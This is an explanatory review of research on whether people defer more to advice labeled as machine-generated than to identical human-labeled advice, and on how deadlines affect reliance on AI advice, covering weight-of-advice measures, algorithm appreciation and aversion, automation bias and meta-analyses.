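# Deference to advice labeled as machine-generated under time pressure

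## The claim and how deference to advice is measured

People often treat the same advice differently depending on whether they think it came from a machine or a person, and they often rely on advice more when time is short. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study both tendencies, but they have done much less work on whether the two combine, so that a deadline leads people to favor a machine's advice over a person's.

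For example, a junior doctor in an emergency department might have ten seconds to judge an X-ray of a wrist. The bone looks intact to the doctor, but the screen shows the word "fracture" beside the image, with a tag below it that reads either "AI" or "human expert". The image and the recommendation are the same under both tags. Is the doctor more likely to defer to the recommendation when the tag reads "AI", and would that difference be smaller if the doctor had ten minutes?

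### Three claims in one

"People in a hurry defer to machines" bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The source label changes deference. The source label is what people hear about who or what produced a piece of advice, whether or not it is true. Deference means moving one's judgment toward the advice, or adopting it outright.
- Time pressure changes deference. Time pressure is a limit on decision time short enough to change how people decide.
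- Time pressure changes the label gap, which is deference to machine-labeled advice minus deference to the same advice labeled as human. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on another.

The claim that a deadline particularly increases deference to AI-labeled advice requires a change in the label gap, the difference between how often people follow AI-labeled and expert-labeled advice. Showing that labels and deadlines each affect deference does not establish this. For example, unhurried doctors might follow AI-labeled advice 40% of the time and expert-labeled advice 30% of the time, while hurried doctors follow them 55% and 45% of the time. The gap would be 10 points in both cases, because the deadline would have raised deference to both kinds of advice by 15 points.

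Most of the available evidence doesn't test time pressure and the advice label together. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology study, participants estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue with advice from an AI. Their average reliance on the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Nobody received the same advice under a human's name, so the increase could reflect greater deference to advice of any kind. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) varied the label on identical advice but not the time available.

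Few experiments vary both the label and the time pressure, and those that do are small and disagree. Van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis with 74 participants, found that time pressure made people less inclined to go against poor AI advice but did not make them rely more on good AI advice. Voorter (2026), in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis with 71 participants, found no effect of the label, the deadline or the two together. The claim about the label gap is therefore still a hypothesis. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure deference.

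### The judge-advisor experiment

In the most common design, a judge answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer to it, then answers again. The second answer is final, and in many studies the judge earns a bonus if it is accurate. The psychologists Sniezek and Buckley introduced the design in 1995 to separate the influence of advice from the social interaction of a group discussion, according to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017). In many versions the adviser is not present, and the judge sees only a number that the computer generated or that somebody gave in an earlier experiment.

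Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then answered the questions again, with the screen showing their own earlier estimate (say, 1905) next to that of "advisor K" (say, 1830). The computer drew the advice at random from 50 estimates that other people had given. Participants never saw the correct dates, and they earned one shekel for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. An experimenter can use this design to test source labels by keeping the adviser's number fixed and changing only the description of its source.

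Without a person's first answer, given before they see the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person gave way to the advice or already agreed with it. Voorter's participants saw the advice before they chose anything, and Voorter counted every choice that matched the advice as advice taken. If a deadline changes what people would have chosen on their own, the matching rate can change even when deference stays the same.

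Experimenters must also decide whether to impose the deadline on the first answer, given before the advice, or on the second, given after it. Rushing the first answer probably makes it worse, and people who know less give advice more weight. In Yaniv's experiment, the less accurate half of the participants gave the advice a weight of 0.33, against 0.20 for the more accurate half. People who have just made a bad guess in a hurry may therefore have good reason to follow advice. Rushing only the second answer leaves the first guess intact and is closer to the doctor's problem of weighing a recommendation with no time to think about it.

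### Weight of advice

For numerical answers the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of a possible 60, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted it. The formula works in either direction. The average weight in Yaniv's first experiment was 0.27, and a participant who moved by that much from 1905 toward 1830 would have ended up at about 1885. (The canal opened in 1869, so meeting advisor K halfway would have been nearly perfect.)

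Logg and colleagues note that a person who wants to be accurate should generally average their own estimate with that of a single randomly chosen adviser, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, but that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. Yaniv calculated the best weight for each question after the fact, and the average was 0.44. More deference is therefore not necessarily a mistake, since a deadline that raised the weight of advice from 0.3 to 0.4 could make people more accurate.

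The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small changes can produce extreme weights. For example, a person who starts at 100, sees 102 and settles on 105 gets a weight of 2.5. The weight is above 1 whenever someone moves past the advice and below 0 whenever they move away from it. Yaniv treats the measure as well defined only when the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice, as it did in over 95% of cases. Logg and colleagues changed weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0.

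Measurement choices like these can change the results quite a lot. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts with advice from a human expert or from an AI, including one described as a personal AI. A single weight fitted to the pooled data was 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. The weight of advice was 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert, after the analysis dropped every case where the advice was within five units of the first forecast and limited the remaining values to the range from 0 to 1. Both 95% intervals for the pooled weights run from under 0.4 to about 0.7, so a difference of 0.03 is little evidence of a real gap. Still, the same forecasts showed no label gap by one method and a slight gap in the human's favor by the other, which is a reason to be cautious about small gaps in general.

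An average weight can also hide differences in how people respond to advice. An average of 0.3 could describe a group in which everyone moves three tenths of the way toward the advice, or one in which three people in ten adopt it and the rest ignore it. Of the 450 individual answers in Yaniv's first experiment, 58% gave the advice a low weight (up to 0.3), 20% a medium weight and 22% a high weight (0.7 or more). Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model declining the advice, adopting it whole and settling somewhere in between as separate responses, each with its own probability. The distinction seems especially relevant to deadlines, since working out a compromise takes time. A time limit could push people from compromise into all-or-nothing responses without changing the average.

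People can use advice even when its measured weight is zero. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) reported six experiments in which people were much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was close to it. Such advice still raised their confidence, so they had used it as confirmation, which the formula does not measure.

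### Switching, and choosing whose answer counts

The doctor's decision is yes or no, so researchers can't measure how far it moves toward the advice. They can instead use the switching rate, which is how often people abandon their first choice when the adviser disagrees with it. The rate excludes cases of agreement because there is nothing to switch. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applies the judge-advisor steps to a yes-or-no question. Participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and, to check that they had read it, were asked to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they predicted again and gave a new confidence rating. The confidence ratings capture changes that the switching rate misses, since a participant who drops from 7 to 2 but keeps the first answer counts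 as not having deferred at all.

Another approach is to measure deference through a choice that affects participants' pay. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants forecast how well business school applicants would do, with a bonus of a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came close enough. Before the first round, participants chose whether their own forecasts or those of a statistical model would determine the bonus for all ten rounds. They could not blend the two.

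These measures can give different results for the same person. Suppose someone first estimates 100, sees advice of 160, and settles on 130 when the advice is labeled "machine" and 118 when it is labeled "human". The weights on the advice are 0.5 and 0.3, a clear gap in the machine's favor. If the question is instead whether the true number is above 140, the adviser's answer is yes, but the person answers no before the advice and under both labels, so the label gap is zero. If offered a bet on either their own answers or the machine's, the same person may well choose their own, and would then appear to distrust machines despite having given the machine's advice half the weight.

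Real data show similar splits between measures. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how far the advice moved them. That depended mostly on how far the advice lay from their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, examined a conflict between two groups of studies on how feedback about accuracy changes people's preference for algorithms. One group had asked people to choose between forecasts, while the other had measured how far people moved toward advice. When Harvey and De Baets used the choice method on the kind of task where others had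 measured advice taking, the conflict disappeared. Two experiments on deadlines could likewise contradict each other because they measure deference differently.

### Appreciation, aversion, automation bias and overreliance

Four terms recur in this literature, and writers sometimes use them as if they were interchangeable.

Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg and colleagues, means giving more weight to advice labeled as a machine's than to the same advice labeled as a person's. Algorithm aversion means giving less weight to a machine's advice than to a person's or one's own. Dietvorst and colleagues described its classic form, which appears after people have seen the machine make mistakes, and the term is also tied to their way of measuring it. In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, Schultze and Darrah report that most judge-advisor studies find appreciation or no difference,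 and that the few that find aversion have methodological problems.

Overreliance is accepting machine advice when it is wrong. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the wrist is intact but the recommendation tagged as AI is "fracture". A doctor who accepts it has over-relied on it, and if the image plainly shows a sound bone, the doctor has also shown automation bias. Neither is enough to show algorithm appreciation, because the doctor might have accepted the same wrong recommendation just as readily from a human expert. A doctor who trusts the AI tag more than the expert tag when the recommendation is correct shows appreciation without overreliance.

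*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defenses, and argues that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors. That is a serious problem whether or not labeling advice as machine-generated increases deference. But the incidents cannot show that people deferred because the guidance came from a machine, since there is no comparison group that received the same bad guidance from a person.

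### Compared with whom?

Whether people appear to trust a machine can depend on what the experimenter compares it with. Comparing it with people's own judgment is the most likely to mislead. Yaniv cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people gave their own forecasts about double the weight of a statistical one. That left the statistical forecast with about a third of the weight, while Yaniv's students gave their fellow students a weight of 0.27. The tasks differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but it's at least as likely that people overrate themselves as that they underrate machines.

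Comparing a machine with another person removes that problem, but researchers must then choose which person. If it is an anonymous peer, people may favor the machine only because an algorithm sounds more competent than a stranger. An expert is a stronger comparison, but Logg and colleagues point out that there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves, which makes it hard to call a preference for the expert a bias. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) used both comparisons in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. Their participants judged X-rays for fractures with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or from a human, who was a layperson in one experiment and an expert radiologist in the other. Participants were more cautious about the algorithm's advice in both experiments.

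Time pressure may not affect every comparison between machine and human advice equally. If it pushes people toward whichever source sounds most competent, it could widen a machine's lead over a peer without helping it against a radiologist. Voorter compared ChatGPT with "another participant", so a null result in that experiment does not settle what a doctor would do with ten seconds to decide and advice that might be labeled "human expert".

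## How a machine label changes the weight given to the same advice

When people have time to think, they usually move their estimates further toward a suggested number if they believe an algorithm produced it than if they believe it came from their peers. This difference shrinks or reverses when the human adviser is an expert, when people think humans are better at the task, and, in some experiments, after people have seen the machine make mistakes. The difference therefore varies a lot between situations even before a deadline is added.

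### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues ran the best-known experiments. In the first, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and estimated again. The advice was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, and the man weighed 164 pounds. Some participants read that the number was the average estimate of people in a past experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true and differed in little except the word "algorithm", but the average weight of advice was 0.30 when the advice was attributed to people and 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm.

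The team found the same pattern with forecasts of songs' places on the Billboard Hot 100 chart and in a matchmaking task, where participants read a description of a man or a woman and predicted how much that person would like a stranger in a photograph.

| Task | Participants | Source under the human label | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's weight | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
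| Chart positions of ten songs | 215 | Average of 275 people | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Man's weight, student sample | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Another visual estimate | 671 | One person picked at random from 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The gaps run from 0.10 to 0.16. Cohen's d, a common way to compare such gaps across studies, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Most of these experiments have a d between 0.33 and 0.44, conventionally a small to medium effect. The gap is about as large when the human label refers to a crowd as when it refers to one person, so wariness of a lone stranger can't fully explain it.

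The last experiment in the table differs from the others because participants learned how each adviser had arrived at its number. The human advice came from one person, while the algorithm combined the estimates of all 314 people. The best weight was therefore about 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but they fell short of the best weight by 0.66 for the algorithm, compared with 0.26 for the person.

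In the first experiment, older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones, and people who found the task hard did not rely more on either source. People who were more comfortable with numbers gave the algorithm somewhat more weight. The preference for the algorithm also held when 52 students could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm's.

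Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers who study judgment and offered them a chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give the human-labeled advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm-labeled advice, but participants had given it 0.11 less.

### When the alternative is one's own judgment

People's preference for an algorithm's answer shrinks when the alternative is their own. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 403 people prepared to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy. Before they saw the state or made an estimate, they chose whose answer would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose a statistical model, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves.

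Participants' confidence ratings suggest that preference for the model weakened because people had more confidence in their own estimates than in a fellow participant's (2.86 against 2.53). Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72).

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants decided whether statements were true or false with help from an AI that gave the probability that each statement was true. The probabilities were calibrated, so someone who followed the AI on statements it rated 90% likely to be true would be right about 90% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants were right less often than they would have been by following it, which means they gave its advice too little weight.

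To find out why participants underused the AI, the economists compared their judgments with and without the AI's probability, and estimated how strongly they responded to the AI and to their own information. Participants responded to the AI about as strongly as an ideal reasoner would have, but too strongly to their own information. Mistakes in combining the two accounted for at least 7.7% of all wrong answers. Earlier work on medical diagnosis by Agarwal and others instead attributed the underuse to too little confidence in the AI, so the explanation found for fact-checking may not apply to X-rays.

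The fact-checking experiment didn't show any participants the same probabilities under a human's name, so it doesn't measure how the machine label changed the weight people gave them. It does show that people can underuse a machine's advice without distrusting the machine.

### Seeing the machine make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some participants saw how well the model had done, some saw how well the human had done, some saw both, and some saw neither. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People also lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

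*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same team of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, describes beliefs from the earlier study that may explain this. People tended to think that algorithms were better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, and that humans were better at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and detecting exceptions to the rule. Someone who holds those beliefs has reason to expect a machine that makes an error to make similar ones again, whereas a person may do better next time.

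The 2015 paper is compatible with Logg and colleagues' findings. Later writers often cited it as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, which would contradict those findings, but the two papers made different comparisons. Logg's main experiments compared two outside advisers, and participants knew nothing about either one's record. Dietvorst's main comparison was between a machine and the participant, after feedback on performance. The results agree where the designs overlap. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control groups, who saw no performance data, either preferred the model or were indifferent.

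Comparison with oneself can't be the whole explanation. In some of Dietvorst's conditions, the alternative to the model was another participant's forecast, and people were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it err. Two thirds of Logg's participants also preferred a model to themselves when they had no feedback. Feedback therefore seems to explain much of the difference. If so, adding it to a judge-advisor experiment should turn algorithm appreciation into aversion.

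The evidence so far goes against the prediction. Schultze and Darrah suspected that judge-advisor studies rarely found aversion because participants seldom had the information to see that the algorithm was good but imperfect. In a preregistered study, they created the best conditions they could for aversion, but found appreciation. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, reported the same result from two preregistered studies with identical advice and performance feedback. They had also hoped to reduce aversion by describing some of the advice as a combination of human and algorithmic judgment, but participants gave it no more weight than advice from the algorithm alone. These were conference talks in 2025 and 2026, and they may share an experiment. Their abstracts give no effect sizes, so they are better evidence about the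 direction of the gap than about its size.

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) followed people for longer. Over ten rounds, 87 online participants forecast a river's level to decide how high to stack sandbags, and lost tokens for every centimeter of error. The advice was labeled as coming from either "an algorithm" or "an expert", but the numbers were the same. Participants learned the true level after each round. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. All the later advice was good.

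After the first round, the weight of advice did not drop more in the algorithm group than in the expert group. The estimated difference was 0.01 or −0.08, depending on which other factors the analysis took into account. This is evidence against the idea that people punish machines more than humans for errors. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert.

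Neither result is very secure. The standard error on the first was about 0.13, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop. The larger recovery was significant at the 5% level in only one of two analyses. Leffrang and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice from absolute distances, so moving away from the advice counted as following it. The results are weak evidence of a lasting preference for algorithms, but they count against a large and immediate penalty for machine error.

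The kind of decision participants face may better explain the difference between the studies. Dietvorst's participants had to choose between leaving a whole series of forecasts to an algorithm and making them all themselves, whereas participants in a judge-advisor experiment see one piece of advice at a time and always make the final decision.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were more willing to use a statistical model when they could change its forecasts. In its first study, 288 people forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a math test and could use the model's forecasts. All of them read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20. Those who chose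 the model adjusted its forecasts by an average of 4.71 percentiles when allowed up to 10, and overruled an average of 8.54 forecasts when allowed 10. In later studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people's willingness to use the model did not depend on how large the permitted adjustments were, and being able to adjust its forecasts kept them from losing confidence in it after an error.

Errors may therefore turn people against a machine mainly when they can't overrule it. This remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments held feedback constant and varied only how people could respond to the advice. But it fits Harvey and De Baets's finding that results on feedback stopped conflicting once preference was measured the same way. The emergency doctor can overrule the AI on one X-ray and accept its advice on the next, which is more like replacing individual forecasts than handing over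 all twenty.

### Who people think is better at the task

The label's effect also depends on how good people believe machines are at the task. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people four tasks: identifying the art period of paintings, recognizing American cities from photographs, guessing from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000, and spotting sarcasm in online posts. Each of these initial experiments had between 94 and 147 participants. They marked their answer and their confidence on a slider, saw advice next to an icon of a computer or a person, and could then adjust the slider. Under both icons, the advice was based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, and everyone read that its source was 80% accurate.

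Participants on average expected AI to beat the average person on the painting, city and income tasks, and they were more likely to move the slider when the advice was labeled as coming from AI rather than from humans. They moved it in 52.3% of cases with the AI label and 46.0% with the human label for paintings, 54.5% and 48.2% for cities, and 47.5% and 41.8% for incomes. They expected people to do better on sarcasm, where they moved the slider in 34.0% of cases with the AI label and 39.8% with the human label.

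The label affected whether people used the advice, but not how much they changed their answers when they did. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this as a two-stage process, in which people first decide whether to take the advice and then how much to change their answer. A gap in the average weight given to advice, such as those Logg and colleagues found, could therefore arise entirely because more people use the machine's advice. A time limit might also affect only the first decision.

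Prior beliefs had a less consistent influence than the sarcasm result suggests. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting task with the same advice but told people that its source was 65% or 95% accurate, instead of 80%. At 80%, people were more likely to use advice from the source they thought was better at the task. At 65% this relationship disappeared, and at 95% the estimated relationship was reversed. The researchers suggest that the stated accuracy may change how much prior beliefs matter. If so, a machine label might matter most when people have only a rough idea of how good the advice is.

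This would be consistent with a much broader analysis, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which combined 346 results from 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Of the sample and task characteristics examined, only information suggesting how good the advice was had its own effect on the weight people gave it. A label such as "algorithm" or "expert" may be another piece of such information.

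### Experts giving advice and experts receiving it

Machine advice can lose its advantage over human advice when the human is an expert rather than a peer. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) gave students at the University of Osaka 30 Japanese news articles, each written partly by a human and partly by GPT-2, an older language model. The students estimated how much of each article the human had written. They then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or another student, and could revise their own. The advice appeared for ten seconds, but the students otherwise had no time limit.

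In Fu and Hanaki's study, the average weight of advice was 0.592 for ChatGPT and 0.326 for other students. Unlike Logg and colleagues, Fu and Hanaki used real estimates from each source, so the advice differed as well as the label. ChatGPT's estimates were barely more accurate on average (0.721 against 0.719 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they may have differed in other ways that students could notice, such as how extreme they were.

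In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions, adding advice from university linguists. Students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.551 and ChatGPT's 0.505, while the weight on advice from earlier students stayed at 0.322. ChatGPT's weight had fallen from 0.592 in the first sessions, held in 2023 and 2024, even though students were using it more often by 2025. Fu and Hanaki think that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text may have changed. The difference between the linguists and ChatGPT is small and could easily change in another sample, since the groups had only 44 and 42 people. The gap between ChatGPT and other students is much larger and appeared in both sets of sessions.

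People don't always give more weight to advice labeled as an expert's than to advice labeled as a machine's. In Leffrang and colleagues' flood experiment, the human adviser was also an expert, but participants gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.40 over all rounds and the expert 0.31. They saw the average error of the adviser's past forecasts alongside each new one, which may have reduced the effect of the title "expert". Van Maanen and colleagues, by contrast, found that people judging X-rays were more cautious about an algorithm's advice whether the human alternative was a radiologist or a layperson. An expert label may matter more in medicine than in flood forecasting, but there are too few comparable experiments to be sure.

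Logg and colleagues also examined the expertise of the person receiving the advice. They compared 301 people recruited online with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events, including Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 and Britain beginning the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

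The professionals hardly moved toward any advice, which hurt their accuracy. The two groups were about equally accurate with human-labeled advice, but the online participants were more accurate than the professionals when the label was "algorithm". The professionals did not distrust the algorithm in particular; they used so little of any advice that the label could not make much difference. The groups also differed in other ways (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example), so expertise may not be the only cause.

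Vodrahalli and colleagues found no gap among doctors either. They asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy skin lesions and gave them advice from a trained image classifier. The advice was labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. The dermatologists changed their answers in 29.7% of cases under the AI label and 29.8% under the human label, and their accuracy rose by about six percentage points with both. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to take advice. The sample was too small to rule out a modest gap, and the human adviser was presented as an unknown person rather than a colleague they knew and trusted.

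### What the meta-analyses find

The experiments above mostly show a preference for algorithms over peers, but the largest collections of studies show an average preference for humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people in *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of how consumers respond to AI. On average, consumers responded less favorably to AI than to humans (Cohen's d = −0.21).

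Their results file, *Descriptive Statistics*, shows why this average doesn't contradict Logg and colleagues. About 81% of the effect sizes come from comparisons with a human expert. When the human was not an expert, the average effect was practically zero (0.01). Also, only 15% of the effect sizes measure actual behavior, while many of the others measure people's feelings or opinions about AI rather than how far they would follow its advice.

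The effect also varies widely around the average. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. A new study could therefore find a strong preference for either humans or AI and still be consistent with the earlier ones. Some of the variation is associated with the features in this table, where each number is an average d.

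| Feature of the study | Less favorable to AI | More favorable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | Expert: −0.27 | Non-expert: 0.01 |
| AI's performance | Worse than the human's: −0.53 | Better than the human's: −0.11 |
| AI's autonomy | Extensive: −0.28 | Limited: −0.05 |
| Design | Same people judge both sources: −0.38 | Different people judge each: −0.19 |
| Period | 2015–2019: −0.42 | 2020 onward: −0.12 |
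| Consequences | High: −0.28 | Low: −0.17 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. The effect of autonomy fits the 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people accepted a model more readily when they could change its forecasts. The effect of design is a reason for caution about experiments that give each participant advice under both labels, since seeing both may bring out a preference for humans that seeing only one would not. The collection stops at work published in 2023, so it contains very little about chatbots, and attitudes were already shifting in AI's favor.

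These findings come from comparing studies, not from experiments. Studies that used an expert as the comparison may also have involved more serious decisions, for example, which makes the two influences hard to separate. The comparison group still has the best support as a cause of differences in the label gap, because Fu and Hanaki's experiment had a consistent result. There is less evidence about performance, because more than 60% of the effect sizes lack information about how well the AI did compared with the human.

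A second large review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, *Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), proposes that results vary because people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. The review covers 442 effect sizes from 163 studies and 82,078 people. The average effect favored AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans when either one failed (d = −0.50).

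MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an article about the review, reports that the studies covered 93 kinds of decision. People tended to favor AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable people would consider AI in each situation and how much the task called for personal treatment. The rule is therefore based on the coders' ratings rather than the original participants' beliefs.

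Vodrahalli and colleagues' sarcasm result fits the rule, since people thought humans were more capable and preferred the human label. Logg and colleagues' matchmaking task fits less well, because guessing whom Julia would like seems very personal, yet participants gave the algorithm more weight. The rule is also hard to apply to the emergency doctor. A patient may want a human who sees them as an individual, but a doctor checking an image for a broken bone may see the task as an impersonal technical problem.

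The two reviews disagree about robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that appreciation is stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, but the consumer meta-analysis found that responses to robots were the most negative, with a d of −0.83. That figure comes from only 13 effect sizes, and the two reviews include different studies. Both reviews found that people were less favorable to AI when they judged it side by side with a human.

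Another meta-analysis separates people who must act on advice from people who only evaluate it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes the result without giving effect sizes. People deciding whether to follow a recommendation generally preferred it to come from a human, while those who only rated the content showed no significant preference. For example, people were more willing to adopt a health plan that a human recommended, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they didn't have to act on it.

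This seems to conflict with the judge-advisor experiments, where people do act on the advice and still tend to favor the algorithm. Personal relevance may explain the difference, since the preference for humans in the same meta-analysis was weaker when a decision mattered little to the person making it. Logg and colleagues' participants could win $10 in a raffle for estimating a stranger's weight, but the answer didn't otherwise affect them.

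## How time pressure changes reliance on machine advice

In experiments where the adviser is always a machine and only the available time varies, people under time pressure usually follow the machine's advice more. The effect is modest in most experiments, absent in some, and reversed in one study where people had too little time to reconsider an answer they had already given. These experiments measure whether a deadline makes people rely more on a machine and whether they end up worse off. Because no participants received the same advice labeled as human, the results cannot show that a deadline makes people prefer machine advice to human advice.

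### Agreement, accepted errors and accuracy

Discussions of reliance under time pressure often confuse three changes. People may agree with the machine more often, accept more of its mistakes, or get more answers wrong simply because they are rushing. For example, a border officer who has to check passports faster than usual may make more mistakes. If a good face-recognition system corrects most of them, the officer will switch to the system's answer more often than before, without trusting it more or accepting more of its errors.

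*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) measured all three in a task much like the officer's. In the study, 129 people in the US judged whether each of 78 pairs of photographs showed one person or two. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system, and answered again, taking as long as they liked over both answers. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. People with no time limit usually take five or six seconds over such a pair, so the two-second limit was severe and the ten-second limit was hardly a restriction.

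In a study by Hua and colleagues, participants changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8% after a ten-second look, or about 20% more often under time pressure. Hua and colleagues attribute the extra switching to less accurate first answers. The averages in the paper imply that first answers were wrong about 37% of the time after two seconds and 32% after ten, or about 15% more often under pressure, so lower accuracy could account for most of the extra switching.

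The system's help roughly halved the gap in accuracy. Final answers were right 77.6% of the time after two seconds and 79.8% after ten. Both figures are well below the 92.3% that participants would have scored by copying the system every time, so even the most rushed participants overruled it too often.

It is unclear whether time pressure made participants accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, seeing its decision reduced participants' accuracy by 44% in the two-second condition, 45% in the five-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition. The reduction was larger under the two shorter limits, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The system was wrong on only two face pairs in each condition, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference. An earlier experiment by the same team, with an easier set of faces, found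 effects in the same direction on the main questions, but none were significant.

Participants' confidence affected switching more than the quality of the advice did. Those who had marked their first answer as a guess switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs where it was right and 33% of the pairs where it was wrong. Those who had answered "definitely" switched on 6.7% of pairs, whether the system was right or wrong. Participants couldn't look at the photographs again, so they had little basis for deciding except their initial confidence and the system's stated accuracy.

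### When hurried people accept more wrong advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a deadline increases overreliance. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a short reason. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the case, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it.

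In the main experiment, 316 people worked through as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. About half of them saw two timers. One counted down the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers. Participants who answered before seeing the advice then had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. The timers never cut anyone off, so the pressure was psychological. Overreliance in this table is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants adopted. In the accuracy score, a second-best medicine earned half a point.

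| Assistance | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Overreliance, without and with timers | Accuracy, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86, 44 | – | 0.66, 0.51 |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 76, 41 | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.74 |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79, 55 | 0.36, 0.44 | 0.79, 0.76 |

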